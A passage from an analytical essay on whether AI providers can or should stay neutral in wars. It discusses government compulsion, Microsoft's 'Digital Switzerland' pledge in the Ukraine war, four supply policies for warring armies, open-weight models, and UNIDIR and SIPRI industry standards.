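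Emergency powers go further because they can make refusal an offence. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government may use it to remove usage limits from an AI contract. The Act clearly lets the president make companies accept and prioritise certain defence orders, but making a company retrain a model or supply a product on terms it has never offered is a larger step. China's laws are broader on paper. Its 2017 intelligence law requires every organisation to support state intelligence work, and its 2010 mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian resources. A Chinese provider that wanted to stay out of a war in which China was fighting would have little legal basis for doing so.

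Governments can force a provider to cut off a service as well as to supply it. In March 2025, when the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the US satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to a programme through which Washington shared commercial images. Reuters had reported in February that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink to press Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report.

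Dependence on one supplier can help either the supplier or the government. Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off. Ukraine had no comparable replacement, so it could protest his decisions but not ignore them. The US military also depended on Anthropic at first, which probably explains both the six-month transition and the threat of compulsion. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Replacing Claude was slow because each connection had to be removed separately and each new model needed security approval, but the department finished within about seven months. Three other laboratories were willing to accept its terms, so it no longer needed to compel Anthropic.

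Which government applies the pressure also matters under neutrality law. The United States was fighting Iran, so it owed Iran no neutrality, and its treatment of Anthropic did not violate neutrality law. But if State N, which is neutral, ordered its provider to keep product (b), the targeting system, running for A's army, N could no longer describe the supply as private trade, because the company would be carrying out N's decision.

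Threats are harder to classify than orders. Suppose N's ministry tells the provider to serve A or lose all its government contracts. On Tang's broad reading, N is supplying A indirectly. A lawyer who prefers the narrower reading might answer that the provider could still have refused and lost the contracts. That answer becomes less convincing as the threat grows, and if N could put the company out of business, the provider would have little real freedom to refuse.

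## Neutrality as a policy a company adopts

Neutrality law does not oblige an AI provider to treat two armies alike, but the provider can promise to do so, or promise something else, such as serving no army. Technology companies made similar promises about cybersecurity, and a war tested them within five years.

### The "digital Switzerland"

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that governments should agree on a treaty against cyberattacks on civilians in peacetime. He also wanted technology companies to act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland". Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), the written version of the proposal, promises to protect customers everywhere and never to help attack them ("100 percent defense and zero percent offense"). Companies would give security patches to every user, regardless of the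 attacker, and would refuse to help any government, including their own, with offensive operations.

Another Microsoft executive, Scott Charney, said that when one country attacks another, Microsoft sees one customer attacking another. In *Digital Switzerlands*, Eichensehr (2019) interprets this kind of neutrality as treating governments equally, so that a company does for the United States only what it would do for every other state. Apple had made a similar argument when it resisted an order to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, saying that other governments would then demand the same tool. Eichensehr adds that the position suited the companies commercially, since in 2017 the United States provided only about 37 percent of Apple's sales and 47 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company.

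That November, Smith called for a "tech sector accord". According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith adds 'cyber Red Cross' to his 'digital Geneva Convention' call*, he compared the recent WannaCry cyberattack to the battle of Solferino, which led to the founding of the Red Cross. National Law Review's *Tech & Security Companies Sign Cybersecurity Tech Accord* (2018) reports that in April 2018, 34 companies, including Cisco, Dell, Facebook and Microsoft, announced that they had signed such an agreement, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to try to protect all their users from cyberattacks, whatever the attacker's motives, not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", and to report publicly on their progress.

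Eichensehr reads the accord as a promise not to help governments launch cyberattacks, "full stop". But the text covers only attacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, so a signatory could help a government attack an enemy army's command network without breaking its word. The accord also does not mention ordinary sales to armed forces, and it names no one to judge whether a company has complied. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber mercenaries* (2023) later set out principles on companies that sell hacking capabilities.

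The Internet Governance Project's *Searching for that neutral digital Switzerland* (2017) welcomed Smith's wish to put customers ahead of national allegiance, but doubted that companies could do it under pressure from their home countries' police, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

### How the war in Ukraine tested the pledge

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Axios' *Microsoft* (2022) noted that large technology companies prefer not to take sides when they do business in both countries. Microsoft president Brad Smith wrote in *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*, published the same day, that "we are a company and not a government or a country". But the same statement announced Microsoft's cybersecurity help for Ukraine and described close coordination with the Ukrainian and US governments, the EU and NATO.

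On 4 March 2022 Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia and said it was working "in lockstep" with the American, European and British governments. Later that month it gave Ukraine a list of government systems with serious unpatched flaws. GeekWire's *Microsoft's president on turbulent times for the company, country and world* reports that Brad Smith later put the company's commitment to Ukraine at $239 million. Of this, $107 million went towards moving Ukraine's government and much of the country from local servers to the cloud.

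The work Microsoft described in these statements was defensive, so in that sense it kept its promise of "zero percent offense". But it did not treat the two sides equally. Ukrainian volunteers were attacking Russian websites at the time, and Microsoft announced no comparable programme to protect Russian ministries. Even defensive help is not neutral in a war, because an army whose networks keep working can fight better.

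Microsoft kept part of the 2017 idea. President Zelensky wanted the company to cut all ties with Russia, but on 14 March Smith wrote to him that it would keep serving customers there that were not under sanctions, including schools and hospitals. Smith argued that losing software updates could endanger civilians. He also told Zelensky that Microsoft was discussing with Western governments whether to halt existing services, so the continued service depended partly on those governments. According to *Tech workers at Microsoft, IBM urge their companies*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, small groups of employees at Microsoft, IBM and SAP wanted a complete withdrawal.

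Cloudflare, a US company that protects websites from attack, made a similar choice. It defended Ukrainian government sites but resisted calls to cut off Russia, so that Russians could still reach outside information, according to Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026). Both companies took Ukraine's side against the Russian state while trying to keep serving Russian civilians. This position is coherent, but it differs from the one Smith announced in 2017.

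### Serving both armies, or neither

A provider setting a policy before the next war has at least four options. It can serve both armies equally, refuse both armies, serve only civilian and humanitarian users, or openly choose a side on legal grounds.

Equal service means offering both armies the same products at the same price and on the same terms. The provider can check this fairly easily by comparing contracts and hours of support. Equal service is much harder to provide for a targeting system, because neither army would trust a supplier whose engineers also work for the enemy. The richer side will usually gain more, since it can buy more computing power and has more data for the system. A weaker side with no AI industry of its own might still gain more relative to what it had before. The policy is possible only if the provider's home state stays out of the war and permits sales to both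 sides, so an American company could not lawfully offer Iran's army the terms it gives the Pentagon.

A provider that refuses to supply either army has to know its customers and its customers' customers. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a comparison of three companies by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, points out that Palantir and Microsoft use some of Anthropic's technology, which links Anthropic to conflicts in which it may have no contract. A refusal therefore has to bind resellers too. It most hurts the army that has no other supplier, which is often the weaker one.

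Two leading AI companies have dropped rules of this kind. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, though it said it would continue other work with armed forces. It dropped the promise in February 2025. No court or emergency law forced either change. A home state can also penalize a company for refusing, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused only two uses.

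Some organisations want companies to go back to refusing some military work. In June 2026, the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* called on companies and states to stop providing AI for the "military kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The signatories argue that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm. Their demand is narrower than a refusal of all work for armies, because companies could still supply payroll software if they made sure it did not contribute to violations.

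### Serving civilians only

Under the third policy, the provider accepts only users with a civilian purpose, such as hospitals, schools, aid organisations, businesses and households on both sides. This excludes the armed forces and also some organisations outside them, such as an arms factory and possibly a railway that mainly moves troops.

This policy needs the most checking, because the provider has to verify each institution when it signs up and then notice if soldiers start using its account. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, acknowledges that companies may be unable to see what governments do with their services. It recommends that companies examine a government customer's human rights record before signing and ask whether they will have any real way to prevent misuse. Closer monitoring would catch more soldiers, but the provider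 would have to read more of what doctors and aid workers type.

This policy is likely to benefit the two sides more evenly than the others would. If A has bombed B's hospitals and government offices, B's civilians may need the service more, but A's civilians can use it too. The main threat to the policy is sanctions, which often cover ordinary businesses as well as armies. For instance, a provider in the EU could not keep this promise to Russian companies, because EU law forbids it to sell them AI services.

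### Choosing a side by law

The fourth policy openly discriminates between warring parties. The provider refuses to serve an aggressor or any force that commits serious war crimes, and it complies with sanctions. These grounds require different evidence. Sanctions lists are public, and a compliance officer can check them in minutes. Establishing war crimes requires an investigation of particular units and attacks. Identifying an aggressor requires a legal judgement on which governments often disagree.

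This policy helps a weaker victim more than any of the others, but when the stronger side is the victim, it increases that side's advantage. The home state will have little objection as long as it agrees with the provider about who is in the wrong. The policy is hardest to follow when the home state is the aggressor, and a provider that exempts its own government is no longer basing its choice on the law.

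Current country restrictions look similar but use a different test. RTÉ reported that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, "regardless of where they operate". The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists those four countries among the regions. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

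Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies controlled from regions such as China may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services there. It also warns that these companies' products could "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". The security concern is reasonable, but it depends on who controls the customer, not on whether the customer's state has attacked anyone. The policy excludes a Chinese-owned toy maker in Singapore even if China is at peace, while the US military used Claude during a war. The policy aligns Anthropic with its home state, which is a fifth option and probably the most common in practice.

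### Arguments for and against staying neutral

A rule that treats both sides equally can still favor one of them. In September 1991 the UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to the whole of Yugoslavia. When war reached Bosnia the following year, the ban applied to everyone, but the Bosnian Serb forces had inherited much of the old Yugoslav army's equipment and the Bosnian government had not. An AI provider that refused to serve either army could have the same effect if one had its own models and the other depended on foreign ones.

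Defenders of equal rules can reply that the provider did not create the imbalance. To correct it, the provider would have to decide how strong each army should be, which would involve it far more deeply in the war. This reply works for differences that already existed, but it is weaker if the provider adopts its rule in the middle of the war, knowing that only one army still needs the service.

Timing is also the problem with withdrawal. An army plans around the services it has, so cutting one off during an offensive can help decide the battle, as people who spoke to Reuters said had happened with Starlink in southern Ukraine. Leaving then does not restore the situation that would have existed without the company. But staying also affects the battle, and a provider that promised never to leave would have to keep working for an army that was massacring civilians. A better answer is to settle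 the rule in peacetime, take no new military work once a war starts, and end existing work over a fixed period, or sooner if there is evidence of serious crimes.

A company that chooses by law faces the question of who gave it the right to judge. Scientific American's *How Technology Companies Are Shaping the Ukraine Conflict*, an essay on SpaceX's decision to support Ukraine, argues that the beliefs of technology executives now matter as much as those of politicians. Voters can't remove these executives as they can politicians. Eichensehr points out that users who own no shares have no say in how a technology company is run, and that their only real power is to leave, which may be inconvenient. An army may be unable to stop using a company's services in the middle of a war.

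The provider could reduce this problem by relying on public findings instead of its own opinion, such as a decision of the Security Council or the International Court of Justice, or a large majority in the General Assembly, as there was over Ukraine. Many wars have no such finding, so the policy needs a default for unclear cases. Refusing combat uses to both sides seems the most natural one.

Neutrality can also become complicity. Eichensehr gives the example of Switzerland, where a government-appointed commission found that Swiss "business as usual" with German banks during the Second World War had given Germany foreign currency it could use to buy essential goods for its war economy. The transactions did not necessarily break the law of the time. An AI provider could likewise follow every law, treat both armies the same and still help one of them do terrible things.

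A provider can treat both armies equally and still refuse to help anyone attack civilians. This is a good answer to the charge that neutrality means indifference to crimes, if the provider actually looks for them. But companies often adopt neutrality partly because they don't want to look for them.

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) would hold developers to a higher standard. They argue that people are morally responsible for any use of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, even one they did not want. A maker of hammers may not be responsible for every misuse, but AI can improve almost every other military technology, and developers know that armies want it. Developers can reduce their responsibility by taking steps against such uses. The argument makes it hard for a provider to plead ignorance. It is less useful for choosing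 customers, because if military use of nearly every model is foreseeable, a provider needs some other basis for deciding which army to refuse.

### Whether releasing a model to everyone is impartial

A developer that publishes an open-weight model makes the same file available to both armies at the same time, free of charge. Unlike a company that sells subscriptions, it cannot later favour one army by closing the other's account, so publication is more impartial in that respect.

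If only one army has the computing power to run the model, the developer could fairly answer that it did not cause this inequality. That answer would be much less convincing if, a week after a war began, the developer released a model suited to planning air strikes, knowing that only one side could run it.

Licence terms can also make a public release one-sided, at least formally. The licence for Meta's Llama models forbade "military" and "warfare" uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised. Days later, Meta opened the models to US national security agencies and their contractors, and soon extended this permission to close US allies. The permission favoured one group of armies, but the files were already public, so the prohibition mainly disadvantaged armies that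 respect licences.

An open model can also reach a battlefield without its developer doing anything further. Trusilo and Danks describe a Palantir demonstration of a battlefield assistant that used a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, a research group. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. They note that nothing currently prevents a defence contractor, a government or an armed group from building a similar assistant.

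They suggest that developers test models for conflict uses before release, embed digital watermarks in the weights, and monitor and report military applications. Testing could persuade a developer not to publish a particular model. A watermark might later help show whose model an army had used, but it would not stop the army from running the model on its own computers. Publishing the weights therefore makes access impartial but leaves the developer with no power to respond to crimes.

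### What would make a pledge credible

Google and OpenAI showed that a company can easily drop a published rule. Customers and aid organisations that rely on a pledge need to know what would make the company change it, who would decide, and how much warning they would get.

The provider could start by publishing its criteria in peacetime. The criteria would be more useful if they named the bodies whose findings count, the kinds of attack that lead to suspension, and the executives who decide. An army can learn very little from a general clause such as "We may suspend customers who misuse our services." The same criteria have to appear in the contracts. The Global Network Initiative reports that civil society experts recommend a right to end a government contract if the government breaks the contract's terms or its own international obligations.

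Notice periods would protect users who depend on the service. A provider could give, say, 90 days' notice before changing its policy on military customers, so that neither army lost a service overnight. But if the provider is acting because of a crime, notice gives the customer time to move the evidence. The Israeli intelligence unit that used Microsoft's cloud reportedly moved its recordings within days of the first press report. When there is strong evidence of serious crimes, it makes more sense to suspend service immediately and explain fully afterwards.

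Outside reviewers could check whether the company had followed its own criteria. They would need access to its business records and staff, and the company should not be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. They would also need specific complaints. According to the Global Network Initiative, it is much easier for companies to investigate a claim that a particular customer used a particular product to cause a particular harm than a general claim that their services cause harm.

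Hospitals and aid organisations need a separate promise. They often buy through a government ministry, so closing the ministry's account could cut them off by accident. The provider could give them their own accounts, store their data apart from the army's where it can, and guarantee service for a fixed time even if it leaves the country. Smith recognised this need in his letter to Zelensky, but he wrote it three weeks into the war, and a contract signed beforehand would give a hospital more security.

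A provider remains bound by its home state's law whatever it pledges, but it can promise to challenge orders it thinks unlawful and to announce, where the law allows, that a government has overridden its policy. The strongest evidence that a company takes its pledge seriously would be a past case in which it applied the pledge against a large customer or its own government and accepted the consequences.

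### Industry standards from UNIDIR and SIPRI

A common standard would make it harder for an army to replace a provider that refuses it with one that doesn't ask how its AI will be used. The most developed attempt is UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a set of voluntary guidelines still in preparation. They are meant to cover design, data, testing and support after delivery, and to show governments how to buy AI responsibly. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UN representatives gave the project the go-ahead at the 2026 REAIM summit, one of a series of international conferences on military AI.

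Writing for UNIDIR in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) points out that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before an army deploys it. During development, a provider can decide whether a targeting system keeps logs and whether anyone can suspend it remotely. Without such features, even a carefully written policy would be hard to apply during a war.

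Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation contributed to UNIDIR's framework, along with others that chose not to be named. Taking part does not commit a company to anything. UNIDIR describes the goal as responsible conduct and does not propose that companies treat belligerents equally, so a provider could follow the framework fully while arming only one side.

In September 2026, SIPRI brought officials, companies and experts together in Stockholm to discuss how to build humanitarian law into the design and purchase of military AI. It plans to recommend how states can turn their legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry (SIPRI, 2026).

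SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) also warns that consulting companies could give them undue influence over the rules. In it, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun accept that governments need the companies' technical knowledge. Many states insist that decisions remain theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions if officials rely on companies to explain the technology. The warning applies to corporate neutrality too, since a company that helps to define "responsible" conduct has an interest in a definition that its current contracts already meet.

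States have not yet agreed on what they want from these processes. They are due to discuss it in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, under a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee adopted on 30 October 2026.

### The four policies in State N

Assume that N's own law leaves its provider free to choose. In the war that A started against B, the policies would then work out as follows:

| Policy | (a) General model | (b) Targeting system | (c) Open-weight model |
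|---|---|---|---|
| Serve both equally | Both armies may subscribe on the same terms | Both may buy it, each with its own engineers | Public; both armies may pay for help adapting it |
| Refuse both armies | Civilian customers only, including ministries with no military role | Neither army may buy it | Public; no help for either army |
| Civilian and humanitarian users only | Only users whose civilian purpose the provider has verified | Neither army may buy it | Public only if testing finds little military risk; help for civilians only |
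| Choose by law | B's army may subscribe, A's may not | B may buy it while its forces respect humanitarian law | Public; military help for B only |

Equal service works tolerably for product (a) but badly for (b). With (b), the provider would help each army find the other's guns, and it would have to keep its two teams from talking to each other. Refusing both armies is much simpler, because (b) has hardly any civilian customers to protect. The civilians-only policy gives the same result for (b), so its extra checks matter mainly for (a).

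In C's civil war, equal service would mean selling to the rebels as well as the government, and N may have to forbid sales to the rebels under the rule of non-intervention. A provider that used the law to choose which side to serve could serve C's government, on the view that outside states may help a government that invites them, but would have to stop if the government's forces began attacking civilians. Refusing both sides avoids these problems but may hurt the rebels more, because the government's army probably has other suppliers and the rebels may not.

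For most wars, the provider could best defend a combination: no (b) for either army, (a) for civilians in both countries, and the same response to war crimes whoever commits them. The drawback in the war between A and B is that B, the victim, would lose a system that might help it survive. If the General Assembly had condemned A by a large majority and B had no other supplier, the provider would have good reason to choose by law instead. It should have published that exception before A attacked, when nobody could say that it had written the rule to help the side it favoured.
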